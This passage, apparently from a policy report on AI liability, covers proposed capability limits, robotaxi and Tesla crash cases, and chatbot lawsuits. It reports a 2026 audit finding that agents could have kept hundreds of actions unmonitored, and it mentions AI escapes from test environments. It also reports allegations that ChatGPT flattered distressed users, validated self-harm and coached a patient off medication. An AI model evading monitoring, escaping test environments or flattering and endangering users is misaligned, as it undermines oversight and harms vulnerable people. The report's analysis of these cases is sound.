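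OpenAI later proposed its own limits on how far AI should surpass human abilities. The plan, by Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, would require developers to show that their safeguards were adequate before crossing each new capability threshold. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* reports their argument that common standards would keep careful developers from falling behind. They wrote that the September pause had brought a competitive disadvantage. According to РБК-Україна's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати*, such rules would stop competition for market share from making developers take excessive risks.

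This is the same reasoning as in the case of the two invoice firms, which would both gain from a rule that made them verify. It is also a notable admission from a company that sells AI, though the company has an interest in making it, because a common standard burdens a market leader less than a small competitor.

Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, suggested in September that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary. He cited Meta's decision to delay a Muse model, ETV Bharat reported. OpenAI and Anthropic also paused without any agreement, which partly supports his view. But all three companies could tolerate a delay of weeks. Anthropic's February policy suggests that a developer without a lead would be less willing to wait, and that is when coordination would matter most.

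A harder problem is developers who stay outside the agreement. If the leading companies stopped for four months and everyone else continued, the freely downloadable models could catch up. People could then use equally capable systems, possibly with weaker safeguards, and no developer could recall copies already downloaded. A short pause to repair known faults may still be worthwhile, but a long one needs much wider participation or some control over the computing power that outsiders would use to catch up.

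Coordination could also harm customers. Altman and Brockman themselves say that competition gives users more choice and keeps power from concentrating in one company. If rivals agree to release products more slowly, they may keep prices high and delay useful tools along with dangerous ones, which is why such agreements can violate antitrust law. Government approval could reduce the legal risk, though officials would have to judge whether a delay served safety or profits.

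The developers would also need a way to measure progress. OpenAI prefers perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text, combined with other tests. InfoCom reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, concedes that scores are hard to compare between companies and miss gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI calculated its published scores with internal code, so outsiders cannot check them. Its proposal also leaves open who would enforce the limits. A company could therefore report slow progress while its product improved quickly, and its rivals would have good reason to doubt it was keeping the agreement.

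Some of these objections are much weaker against a standard of evidence than against a limit on speed. A speed limit delays every developer, even one that has already shown its model is safe. If developers must instead show that their safeguards work before release, the one that verifies fastest can sell first, so companies have a reason to compete at verification. OpenAI's main test at its first threshold would be whether the model can be monitored, which is easier to check than a general claim that the model is safe.

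Someone outside the company still has to check its systems. METR and Redwood Research, two groups that evaluate AI safety, reviewed OpenAI's internal systems in a 2026 pilot. They found several new weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions unmonitored. OpenAI told them it had since fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

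## Self-driving cars as a test of liability and insurance

AI developers largely decide what outsiders learn about their systems' failures. Companies that run self-driving cars have less control, because a crash on a public road leaves witnesses, damage and often a police report. Victims usually know what hit them and whom to sue. Federal regulators have required reports of such crashes since 2021. California requires companies that run driverless cars to show they could pay $5m in damages, through insurance, a bond or their own funds.

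Miles driven give researchers a measure of use that most AI systems lack. They can divide self-driving cars' crashes by miles driven and compare the result with the rate for human drivers. So far they can do this only for Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. Waymo's competitors don't publish their driverless mileage, according to *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) from IIHS, the crash-test institute that car insurers fund.

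The cars differ in how much they rely on a person. At Level 2 of the industry's scale, the driver must watch the road and be ready to take over at any moment. A Level 3 driver can look away under certain conditions but must respond when the car signals them to take over. A Level 4 car needs no supervision within its limits, such as a mapped city. Waymo runs Level 4 taxis, as Cruise did, while the lawsuits against Tesla concern Level 2 systems. Uber hoped the car it was testing would one day drive alone, but during testing it kept an employee on board to catch the car's mistakes.

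### Uber and Cruise

On 18 March 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a dark road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software kept reclassifying her and did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber had set the Volvo's own emergency braking to be off whenever Uber's software was driving. It had also cut the crew from two employees to one, who was looking at her phone. Keeping the second employee would have cost one more wage per car, so the failure looks preventable.

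Uber immediately stopped all its tests and settled with Herzberg's family within two weeks for an undisclosed sum. Arizona's governor banned Uber's tests eight days after the crash. When Uber resumed testing in Pittsburgh nine months later, it put two employees in each car and left Volvo's braking system on. In December 2020 it sold its self-driving unit to a competitor, Aurora, and invested $400m in that company. By then the pandemic had cut Uber's taxi revenue and investors wanted it to stop losing money, so it is unclear how much the crash contributed to the sale.

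Cruise, which General Motors (GM) controlled, was growing fast in 2023, and GM had told investors to expect $1bn in revenue from it by 2025. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, threw her into the path of a Cruise taxi, and fled. The taxi hit her, stopped, and then pulled over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. The dragging was Cruise's own failure, because its software had not recognized that someone was under the car.

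Three weeks later, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's permits, alleging among other things that Cruise had withheld video of the dragging. Cruise said it had shown the whole video. Lawyers it hired to investigate found that its staff had played the video to officials over a poor internet connection without mentioning the dragging. In a 2024 agreement with federal prosecutors, Cruise admitted that it had filed a false report.

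Press reports put the victim's settlement at $8m to $12m, and Cruise's fines came to about $2.1m. Together these are less than 0.15% of the more than $10bn that GM had spent on Cruise. Losing its permits mattered far more. The California State Assembly names Cruise as the only company to have lost both its deployment permit and its permit to test without a human operator. Cruise stopped driverless rides nationwide, recalled 950 cars to correct their software and dismissed about a quarter of its staff. Its chief executive resigned. GM stopped funding the taxis in December 2024, citing cost and growing competition. A more patient owner might have waited for new permits, so the regulator's effect cannot be separated from the effect of GM's own choices.

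Cruise might have kept its permits if it had told regulators at once that its car had dragged a pedestrian. If so, its failure to disclose this harmed the company much more than the injury did. The threat of a lawsuit can give companies a reason to stay silent, as it has in cyber insurance, but a company that needs a regulator's trust to operate takes a large risk by doing so.

### Tesla's share of a driver's mistake

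The largest award came from a crash in which the driver was careless. On 25 April 2019, George McGee drove his Tesla Model S through an intersection in Key Largo, Florida, at about 62 miles an hour, with Autopilot on, while he bent to look for his phone. The car hit a parked SUV and the couple standing beside it, killing 22-year-old Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo (Insurance Journal, 2026).

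The jury had to decide what Tesla should have done about drivers like McGee. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla could have confined Autopilot to the roads it was designed for, checked drivers' attention more strictly and described the system more honestly. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* notes that the pretrial ruling mentioned a 2016 video, staged by Tesla, in which the company said the person in the driver's seat was there only for legal reasons.

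In August 2025 the jury held Tesla 33% responsible, according to Claims Journal (2026). Gadget Review's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243M Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash Case* reports that the award comprised $42.6m in compensation and $200m in punitive damages, and that Tesla had turned down a $60m settlement. As Tesla's 33% share, the compensation implies a total loss of about $129m, and the jury attributed the other two-thirds to McGee.

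Tesla would have paid for a third of the harm without punitive damages, but with them it owes almost 1.9 times the whole loss. An award that size gives a maker roughly the right incentive if the maker pays after about half of such crashes, and too strong an incentive if it pays after nearly all of them. Florida normally caps punitive damages at three times the compensation, which would reduce the total to about $170m, but Judge Beth Bloom refused to reduce the award.

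Tesla has appealed to the Eleventh Circuit. *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict* (Curley, 2026) reports that in November 2026, more than seven years after the crash, the company was still arguing that the driver's recklessness, not a defect, caused the collision. The designers of the 2019 version of Autopilot had little reason to expect its failures to affect their own budget.

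The appeal has become a dispute about innovation. Business groups warn that the verdict could stifle new products (Kang, 2026, *Tesla's $243M Crash Verdict Can't Stand, Biz Groups Say*). In its brief, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) also objects to a duty to adopt features that are not standard in the industry. A trade association of property and casualty insurers signed the brief too, an example of how insurers sometimes respond to liability by trying to reduce it. An association of plaintiffs' lawyers replied that punitive damages encourage firms to build safer products (Curley, 2026, *Plaintiffs Bar Says $243M Tesla Verdict Doesn't Hurt Innovation*).

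The warning about innovation would be stronger if Level 2 systems clearly saved lives. IIHS (2024) found little evidence that partial automation prevents crashes and compared it to conveniences such as power windows. The objection to requiring non-standard features is also weak on its own, since it would excuse companies for neglecting a precaution as long as the whole industry neglected it. But makers have reason to want to know what standard they must meet before they design a car, and a jury decides that years afterwards.

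Tesla has since settled at least two more suits over deaths in 2023. One victim was a pedestrian in Arizona hit by a car using Full Self-Driving, in a crash that had led to a federal defect investigation (Claims Journal, *Tesla Settles Lawsuit Over Deadly Crash Involving Full Self-Driving*, 2026). The other was a driver in California (Kang, *Tesla, Calif. Family Settle Suit Over Fatal Autopilot Crash*, 2026). The settlements may reflect fear of another large verdict, though Tesla had also settled such cases before 2025.

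### Waymo's crashes and claims

The reinsurer Swiss Re has worked with Waymo on two studies that compare Waymo's liability claims with those of human drivers. Waymo (2023) announced the first, which covered 3.8 million driverless miles in San Francisco and Phoenix and found no injury claims. Waymo had 0.78 property claims per million miles, 76% fewer than the 3.26 for human drivers. Waymo's rate is based on only three claims. Chen and Shladover (2024), in *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems*, point out that Swiss Re had to estimate how far the human drivers drove, so the baseline may be inaccurate.

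The second study, from December 2024, covered 25.3 million miles. Waymo had nine property claims and two injury claims, 88% and 92% fewer than the 78 and 26 expected from human drivers over the same distance. The human estimate was based on more than 500,000 claims over 200 billion miles. The reductions were slightly smaller, at 86% and 90%, when Waymo was compared with newer human-driven cars, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026).

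These figures are useful because liability claims reflect fault as well as damage. But Waymo supplied its own claims and miles, and its employees helped write the studies. One more injury claim would have lowered the 92% figure to 88%. Injury claims can also take years to settle. Swiss Re grouped human drivers by home postcode, so some of their crashes happened elsewhere.

IIHS provides the best independent check. Its researchers discarded about a quarter of the crash reports that Waymo, Cruise and others had filed for 2021 to 2024, because the automation was off, the car was not on a public road or no real crash had occurred. They judged that only 22% of the remaining 736 crashes were serious enough for an ordinary driver to report to the police. Waymo had 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, or 1.3 per million. Human drivers would have had about 200 over the same distance.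 Waymo's rate was 68% lower than that of human drivers overall, 76% lower in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin, where the sample was small, it was 4% higher. Waymo's rate of injury crashes was 81% lower than that of human drivers.

Waymo reports an 82% reduction in injury crashes over 271.3 million miles to June 2026, close to the IIHS estimate. It also reports 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries, about three instead of the expected 58. The agreement with IIHS is reassuring, but IIHS relied on Waymo for mileage and used reports that the operators wrote. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) used a language model to read those reports. The contact data indicated that the automated car had hit the other vehicle in 26 crashes, but the model classified only seven of them that way after reading the operators' accounts.

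Jang also found that about half of driverless cars in crashes had nobody inside. Automated crashes injure someone less often than human crashes, but about 42% of that difference comes from empty cars having no passengers to hurt, rather than from better driving.

Other people cause most of Waymo's serious crashes. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) examined 78 crashes that involved an injury or an airbag deployment, and in 48 of them another vehicle had hit the Waymo from behind. Waymo's own mistakes mostly involved excessive caution. In October 2025, one of its cars strayed onto a freeway it was not approved to use and stopped in the right lane. After more than two minutes, an SUV swerved around it and hit a pickup truck, which fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. Neither vehicle touched the Waymo, and Waymo's safety statistics leave out crashes of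 that kind.

Waymo's safety should make it cheap to insure, but juries may award more against a rich company than against an ordinary driver. If Waymo had 8% as many injury claims per mile as human drivers but paid five times as much for each, its claims would still cost only 40% as much per mile. Human drivers also pay for less of the harm they do. California requires them to carry only $30,000 of cover per injured person, and many have few other assets that a court could take. Full liability for robotaxis can therefore favour human drivers, even though they are more dangerous. This is the best argument that liability could block a useful product, but liability hasn't yet stopped Waymo from expanding to 15 metro areas.

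The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reports that crashes involving Waymos in Los Angeles tripled in 2025 as the company added cars, while the rate per mile fell. Total crashes rose because Waymo drove many more miles. Those extra miles made the city safer overall if they replaced human driving, but possibly not if they replaced bus rides.

### Dangerous mistakes without victims

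Waymo's failures in freeway construction zones exposed a gap in liability. In spring 2026, at least 13 of its cars drove onto closed stretches of highway. Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall Over A Dangerous Driving Glitch* (2026) describes how the company stopped using freeways in May and recalled 3,871 cars in June for a software fix. Waymo later resumed freeway driving. On 5 November, three of its cars entered an active construction closure on Route 101, and the next day another tried to pass police who were slowing traffic on a different freeway.

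Waymo said the closed-lane incidents caused no collisions or injuries, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. Nobody therefore had a claim for damages, however close a construction worker had come to being hit. The punitive damages Weil proposes for near misses would not have applied either, since they require a smaller accident with a victim. But California's DMV could act on the danger alone, and on 11 November it barred driverless Waymos from the state's freeways until the company proved it had corrected the fault. Waymo then stopped using freeways in other states too, where the DMV has no authority, according to Potter (2026), in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

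Recalls have had mixed results. In April 2026 an empty Waymo drove into a flooded road, and Waymo restricted its whole fleet the same day. Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* (2026) explains that Waymo could act this quickly because it owned every car. But school-bus violations led to a new federal inquiry in November, and most of them happened after Waymo said it had fixed the problem. A software recall costs little and takes no car off the road, so it puts much less pressure on a company than a ban does.

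Permit requirements can also delay safe cars. In January, Waymo asked the California Public Utilities Commission (2026) to approve a safety plan for new areas and a new vehicle, and the commission answered in August. If the new service is as safe as the old one, Waymos would have avoided some of the crashes that human drivers caused during those six and a half months.

### What made each company change

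| Company | Precautions at issue | What it paid | What it changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber | A second employee; emergency braking | Undisclosed settlement | Restored both; later sold the unit |
| Cruise | Detecting a person under the car; full disclosure | Reported $8m–12m settlement; about $2.1m in fines | Recalled 950 cars; stopped driverless rides; closed |
| Tesla | Limits on where Autopilot works; checks on drivers | $242.6m award, under appeal; other settlements | Tightened driver checks; dropped disputed marketing terms |
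| Waymo | Recognizing closed lanes, floods and school buses | Claims, mostly of unknown size | Recalled software; left freeways |

Permits have the clearest effect, because Waymo and Cruise changed their operations within days of losing theirs. The effect of damages is much harder to find. Tesla tightened Autopilot's driver checks on about two million cars in December 2023, after a federal investigation and 20 months before the Benavides verdict. According to Fox Business, it later avoided a suspension of its California licence by dropping its disputed "Autopilot" marketing terms. The threat to the licence is the obvious explanation for that change, though a jury had already punished Tesla over similar marketing.

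Fear of damages may also have prevented crashes, but nobody can count crashes that didn't happen. Waymo's rich parent, Alphabet, has a lot to lose in court, which gives Waymo a reason to be careful. Alphabet also has a reputation to protect and enough money to keep testing for years before earning a profit. All three make Waymo more likely to be careful, and no competitor differs from Waymo in only one of them, so the effect of liability can't be isolated. The Texas oil study could compare firms before and after a single rule changed, but there is no similar comparison for the four car companies.

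There is even less evidence that insurers have had an influence. They measured Waymo's risk, but none of the four companies is known to have changed its cars because an insurer demanded it. California's $5m requirement is small compared with the payments to Cruise's victim, let alone the Tesla award, so most of the money for claims that large comes from the companies' own assets.

### Who pays when nobody is driving

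With a Level 2 car, victims normally claim against the driver's insurance, and they can recover from the maker only by showing that a defect or misleading marketing contributed to the crash. As automation improves, safety depends less on the driver's care and more on the maker's, so it makes sense for liability to shift toward the maker. Making Tesla pay for everything in the Benavides case would have given other drivers less reason to watch the road. A Waymo passenger cannot steer or brake, so making Waymo pay does little to reduce anyone's care.

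Passengers still have some influence over safety. Baron's *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways* reports that a cyclist sued Waymo in June 2025, alleging that its taxi had stopped in a no-stopping zone by a bike lane, where a passenger opened a door into her path. Waymo could have chosen a better place to stop, and the passenger could have looked for cyclists before opening the door.

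Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 divides responsibility for self-driving cars between companies and drivers. A company, usually the maker, must take responsibility for how an authorized car drives itself. The government can fine that company or withdraw the authorization. While the car is driving itself, the person in the driver's seat cannot be prosecuted for how it drives, but still has to insure it and respond to requests to take over. The Act also bans marketing that could make drivers think a car can drive itself when it can't. The government planned to bring the full scheme into force in late 2027.

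Under an earlier law, from 2018, the insurer of a self-driving car pays the victim first and can then try to recover the money from the maker. Victims don't have to prove that the software was defective, but the insurer does if it wants the maker to pay. If insurers find that too expensive to prove, car owners will bear the cost through their premiums, and the maker will have less reason to fix the fault.

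The 2024 Act requires self-driving cars to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. That standard is demanding now but could become too low. After one of its cars hit a child in Santa Monica in January 2026, Waymo said the car had braked from 17 miles an hour to under six, and that an attentive human would have slowed less. If courts judged negligence by the same human standard, a maker whose car met it would owe nothing for a crash that a better machine could have avoided at little cost.

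Some makers have accepted liability without waiting for a law. Volvo promised in 2015 to pay for crashes its cars caused while driving themselves, and Mercedes-Benz made a similar commitment for its Level 3 system. Such a promise is good evidence that a maker is confident in its cars, because keeping it would be expensive if they crashed often. These promises cover little driving, though, because Level 3 cars are very rare and the promises don't apply when the human is supposed to be watching.

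### What carries over to general-purpose AI

Many AI agents, like Level 2 cars, do the work while a person is supposed to catch their mistakes. If a developer advertises an invoice agent as autonomous but its contract tells customers to check every payment, the developer is in much the same position as Tesla. IIHS notes that supervising a machine is monotonous and that many drivers trust it too much, so the developer should expect customers to stop checking.

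Permits will be harder to copy for general-purpose AI models. The DMV could bar Waymo from freeways because Waymo knows where its cars are. The uses of a general-purpose model have no such physical boundaries, since the same model may write code for one customer and answer medical questions for another. A developer can restrict some uses by account or subject, but it has to guess the use from the text it receives.

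A good record in one setting may also be weak evidence of performance in another. Waymo's human benchmarks exclude freeways, and a day without a fatality on city streets is no evidence that its cars can recognize a closed freeway lane. Car companies enter new settings one at a time and usually need approval, while customers can put a general-purpose model to a new use whenever they think of one.

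Faults in widely copied software are a danger with both self-driving cars and AI models. Regulators estimated that all 3,791 cars in Waymo's flood recall had the defect, but only cars near a flood could fail because of it. A flaw in a widely used coding model has no such limit, so the low claims in the Swiss Re studies would be a poor guide to what it could cost.

Harm from AI is also harder to count outside traffic. To count crashes, IIHS needed several years of reports, a clear definition of a crash and a company willing to publish its mileage. General-purpose AI has no agreed unit of use. Measuring rare harms takes far more data. At the average American rate, human drivers would cause about three deaths in the 271.3 million miles that Waymo has driven, so a comparison of deaths is only now becoming possible for the best-measured AI system on the road.

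## Lawsuits and statutes that decide who pays

A person hit by a robotaxi can usually show which vehicle did it, and judges have a century of car cases to follow. People who sue over a chatbot often have to argue over more basic questions, such as whether the software is a product. To collect damages, they normally have to prove that the defendant owed them a duty of care, that the product was defective or the defendant careless, that this caused their harm, and that the law compensates that kind of harm. Even then, the defendant can blame the plaintiff or point to a contract that limits its liability.

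The table lists the main cases outside road traffic, the question at the centre of each, and how far each has got.

| Case | Central question | Status |
|---|---|---|
| *Moffatt v. Air Canada* | Duty and carelessness | Ruling for the passenger, 2024 |
| *Garcia v. Character Technologies* | Whether a chatbot is a product | Early ruling for the family, 2025; settlement, 2026 |
| Florida State University shooting suits v. OpenAI | Duty to third parties | Allegations; OpenAI has asked for dismissal |
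| *Raine v. OpenAI* | Causation and misuse | Allegations |
| *Walters v. OpenAI* | Carelessness and loss | Ruling for OpenAI, 2025 |
| *Wolf River Electric v. Google* | Size of the loss | Allegations |
| Authors v. Anthropic | Fixed damages for copying | $1.5bn settlement, 2025 |

No lawsuit over a chatbot injury seems to have produced a trial verdict like the one against Tesla. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco* (2026) reported on 1 December that families were still waiting to learn whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible.

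### Duty and defect

In 2022 Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about discounts for people travelling after a death in the family. It told him he could pay full price and claim the discount within 90 days, although the airline's policy, on another page of its website, did not allow claims after travel. In February 2024 a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia held that Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and awarded him C$650.88 in damages. The tribunal also rejected what it took to be the airline's argument, that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions.

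Other courts don't have to follow that tribunal, but they probably would, because its reasoning is ordinary. A deployer is responsible to its customers for what its chatbot tells them, as it would be for a page on its website. The case did not test whether whoever built the chatbot is liable.

Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies and Google after her 14-year-old son killed himself in 2024. She alleged that he had become obsessed with a chatbot made by Character Technologies. The companies argued that the constitutional right to free speech barred the suit. Claims Journal's *Court Says Google, AI Firm Must Face Mother’s Lawsuit Over Suicide* (2025) reports that Judge Anne Conway found they had not shown this at such an early stage. Conway also let the product liability claims go ahead because they concerned specific design features of the chatbot, as the National Law Review explains. In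 January 2026 the companies agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families on undisclosed terms.

Conway ruled on a motion to dismiss, in which a judge assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true and decides whether they would support a valid claim. No court decided whether the chatbot was defective or caused the death. But losing such a motion is expensive for a developer, because the plaintiff can then demand internal documents and the developer has to weigh a settlement against the risk of a jury trial.

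Product liability doesn't apply to services, so it matters whether a chatbot is a product. If it is, a plaintiff can point to a design flaw and may not have to prove that anyone at the company was careless. In lawsuits that California has grouped together, OpenAI calls ChatGPT a "software based service". If the judge agrees, the product claims will fail, but the negligence claims brought by the families suing OpenAI could survive.

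A developer's duty is least certain when the victim never used its system. In 2025 a gunman killed two people at Florida State University. Vandana Joshi, the widow of one victim, alleges that ChatGPT either failed to piece together the threat from the accused man's conversations or was never designed to recognize it (Hindustan Times, *From murders to suicides*). OpenAI replied that it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to warn anyone (Curley, 2026, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). It also argued that chatbots aren't liable for the criminal use of factual information and that ChatGPT isn't a product (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*).

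The families amended their claims, and on 25 November OpenAI again asked the court to dismiss them (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*). A ruling against the families would leave developers with little legal risk from criminals' use of their models, at least in that court. A broad ruling for the families could make developers responsible for spotting one dangerous person among hundreds of millions of users, and developers might respond by reporting many harmless people to the police. A court could avoid both results by asking what the developer's own monitoring had flagged and what staff did about it.

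### When a person takes the last step

In most of these suits a person took the final action, so the defendant can argue that its software did not cause the harm. Matt and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025 after their 16-year-old son, Adam, killed himself. They allege that ChatGPT validated his most self-destructive thoughts. OpenAI denies this and says any harm resulted at least partly from his misuse of ChatGPT.

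Misuse does not always defeat a claim, since a jury can often divide responsibility, as the Tesla jury did. The developer's share depends partly on whether it could foresee the misuse. A company with millions of teenage users can foresee that some of them will be in distress.

The Raines also allege that OpenAI compressed months of planned safety testing into one week to release GPT-4o before a Google launch. The plaintiffs in the grouped California suits similarly allege that OpenAI rushed ChatGPT to market without adequately testing how its tendency to flatter and agree with users affected their mental health, according to another National Law Review article. If these allegations are true, OpenAI gave up verification to avoid losing ground to a rival, as the economic models describe. But to win, the families would have to show that the tests were too short, and also that longer tests would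 have revealed the fault, that OpenAI would then have corrected it, and that the correction would have prevented the death.

Causation is easier to prove for chatbots than for most software because the company or the user often has a record of the whole conversation. In October 2026 the parents of Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old engineer with epilepsy, sued OpenAI over her death. They allege that ChatGPT drew up a 25-day schedule for stopping her medication and encouraged her to hide it from her doctors. According to a New York Times review of her chats, cited in City News Service's *Parents Sue OpenAI After Daughter Dies During ChatGPT-Advised Drug Taper*, she expressed concern about stopping the drug at least 158 times. After her death, the level of the drug in her blood was about a fifth of the usual minimum.

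This evidence connects the advice to the injury much more fully than any evidence the victim of the stolen bank login would have. The connection is still disputed, because epilepsy can cause sudden death even in people who take their medication. No court has ruled on the allegations.

Records help less when they show only what someone intended. James Gates alleges that ChatGPT helped his wife plan to poison him. Prosecutors dropped the criminal case against her in April 2026 for lack of evidence. A civil court requires less proof than a criminal one, but Gates will still have to show that she acted on the plan and that ChatGPT contributed to it.

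### What counts as a loss

Mark Walters, a radio host, sued OpenAI after ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that Walters had been accused of embezzlement. In May 2025 a Georgia judge ruled for OpenAI without a trial. The journalist had quickly realized that the accusation was false and never published it, so Walters had lost nothing. The judge also found no evidence that OpenAI had been careless, given its warnings to users and its efforts to reduce errors.

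Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, alleges that it lost customers because Google's AI Overview, the summary above search results, falsely said the state's attorney general had sued it. According to AI Central's *The coverage gap*, the company puts its lost sales for 2024 at $25m and is seeking more than $110m. It would have trouble recovering lost sales through an ordinary negligence claim, because courts usually require physical injury or damaged property, but defamation law compensates for a damaged reputation, which is why the company can ask for so much. *The coverage gap* counts the episode among cases that created legal liability, but the company's claims are still only allegations.

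Authors who sued Anthropic could price their loss much more easily. Anthropic had downloaded millions of books from pirate websites. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that training a model on books could be lawful but that keeping a library of pirated copies was not excused. Anthropic then agreed to pay $1.5bn for about 482,000 works, or roughly $3,100 each, and to destroy the pirated files.

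American copyright law lets courts award statutory damages without proof of financial loss. These range from $750 to $30,000 per work, and up to $150,000 if the copying was wilful. For 482,000 works, the total could be anywhere from about $360m to about $72bn. With that much at risk, $1.5bn was a reasonable price for avoiding a trial. The authors could also sue together, so none of them had to pay for a separate lawsuit to recover about $3,100 for one book.

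Most people harmed by AI have no such schedule of damages. If an invoice agent cost 482,000 people $3,100 each, they would have to prove each loss to win, and a court might decide that their circumstances were too different for a single suit. Some victims can still try to sue as a group. In September 2026 a federal judge refused to pause or transfer a proposed class action by women who say Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's AI company, produced sexual images of them, according to Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*.

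Lawyers for the Wan family point out that OpenAI's published rules for its models treat copyrighted text and medical advice differently. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* explains that users cannot override the ban on reproducing copyrighted text, while the guidance against regulated medical advice has lower authority. One would expect this difference from a firm that faces fixed damages for copying and uncertain damages for injuries, but it doesn't prove that damages shaped the rules. A ban on copying is also easier to define, and many people benefit from asking a chatbot about their health.

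Legislatures can extend fixed damages to other harms. California's 2025 law on companion chatbots lets an injured user claim the greater of $1,000 per violation or their actual loss. State attorneys general can also seek penalties without proving that ChatGPT caused any particular death. On 14 October 2026, eight of them sued OpenAI in their own state courts, alleging that it marketed ChatGPT as safe but designed it in ways that endangered children and other vulnerable users (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis (2026), in *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws*). Texas has brought a similar suit, according to The Post Newspaper's *Attorney General Ken Paxton Sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman* (2026). Its consumer law allows penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, which could add up to a large sum if a court counted each misled user as a separate violation.

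### Moving the loss by contract

A developer and a deployer can decide by contract which of them pays. A warranty is a promise about how the product will perform, and the developer owes damages if the product falls short. A liability cap limits those damages. An indemnity is a promise to cover the other side's costs if someone else sues. Software companies commonly sell their products "as is", with few warranties, and cap what they owe a business customer at the fees it paid over the previous year.

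Suppose a payroll company pays $120,000 a year for an AI agent, and the agent sends $5m of clients' money to fraudsters. The company owes its clients $5m but can recover only $120,000 from the developer. If the company has $1m of its own, the clients receive $1.12m and lose $3.88m.

The clients never agreed to the cap, so they can sue the developer directly. But they would have to show that the developer owed a duty to people it had never dealt with, and stolen money is often a purely financial loss that negligence law does not cover. If they won, the developer might have an indemnity from the payroll company, but by then that company would have no money to pay it. The clients will usually bear the loss, which neither firm accepted in the contract.

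The cap also reduces the developer's incentive to test. If testing would lower the chance of this failure from 5% to 1%, it would save the developer $200,000 in expected damages without the cap but only $4,800 with it. If both firms are well informed, the payroll company could make up for this by offering to pay more for a tested agent. But the weaker incentive is a problem when most of the loss falls on the clients because, as Weil and Arnold point out, outsiders cannot bargain over the terms.

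Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic have made one exception by promising, subject to conditions, to defend business customers against copyright claims over what their models produce. Customers wanted protection from claims they could not assess, and the developers knew more about the training data. There is no equally common promise to cover injuries caused by an agent's mistakes.

Contracts become harder to follow when more firms are involved. A commentator in the National Law Review, writing about the 2026 escapes from test environments, notes that the developer, evaluation company and customer may each control part of a system. The commentator advises businesses to check indemnities closely, see whether another firm's insurance covers them, and treat their testing records as future courtroom exhibits. This gives a company a reason to test properly, unless its lawyers discourage written findings,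 as some have in cyber insurance.

### Whose words are they?

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 US law, bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher of content that someone else provided. If a user libels a neighbour on Facebook, the neighbour can sue the user but not Facebook. If the same rule covered chatbots, many of the claims above would fail, however careless the developer had been.

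The best argument against immunity under Section 230 is the law's wording. It protects a service only for content from others, and it treats anyone responsible even in part for creating content as a provider of it. Because a chatbot composes its own sentences, its output arguably falls outside that protection. Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, who wrote Section 230, have both said that it does not protect generative AI, and Justice Neil Gorsuch expressed similar doubts at a Supreme Court hearing in 2023.

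A developer can answer that its model only rearranges what users typed and what other people wrote. This defense is more plausible when an AI summary accurately repeats a false claim from a newspaper, because the summary then resembles the short extracts that search engines have displayed for years. But Wolf River alleges that the lawsuit described in Google's summary did not exist, so Google would find it hard to name anyone else who provided that information.

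Plaintiffs can also avoid the question by suing over design. In February 2026 a California judge tentatively refused to dismiss the state's claim that TikTok's features are addictive and harmful to children, according to Bloomberg Law's *California's TikTok Child Addiction Suit Gets Boost From Judge* (2026). TikTok had invoked Section 230. If that law does not protect a company that mostly shows other people's videos from a design claim, it should offer even less protection to a company whose model writes the messages. But other courts can disagree, and the issue remains unsettled for chatbots.

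### Europe's new rule and the defence that AI did it

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, defines software, including AI systems, as a product. Member states must write the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and it applies to products put on the market after that date. Liability is strict, meaning the victim must prove a defect, the damage and a causal link, but not carelessness.

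The directive also makes it easier for plaintiffs to prove their case. If a plaintiff presents a plausible case, the court can order the company to disclose evidence. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link if the plaintiff shows that it is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. The company can rebut any of these presumptions.

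While a maker controls a product, it stays responsible for faults caused by its updates or by its failure to supply safety updates. It cannot exclude its liability to the injured person by contract. These rules fit AI well because the developer often keeps control of the system and has most of the evidence.

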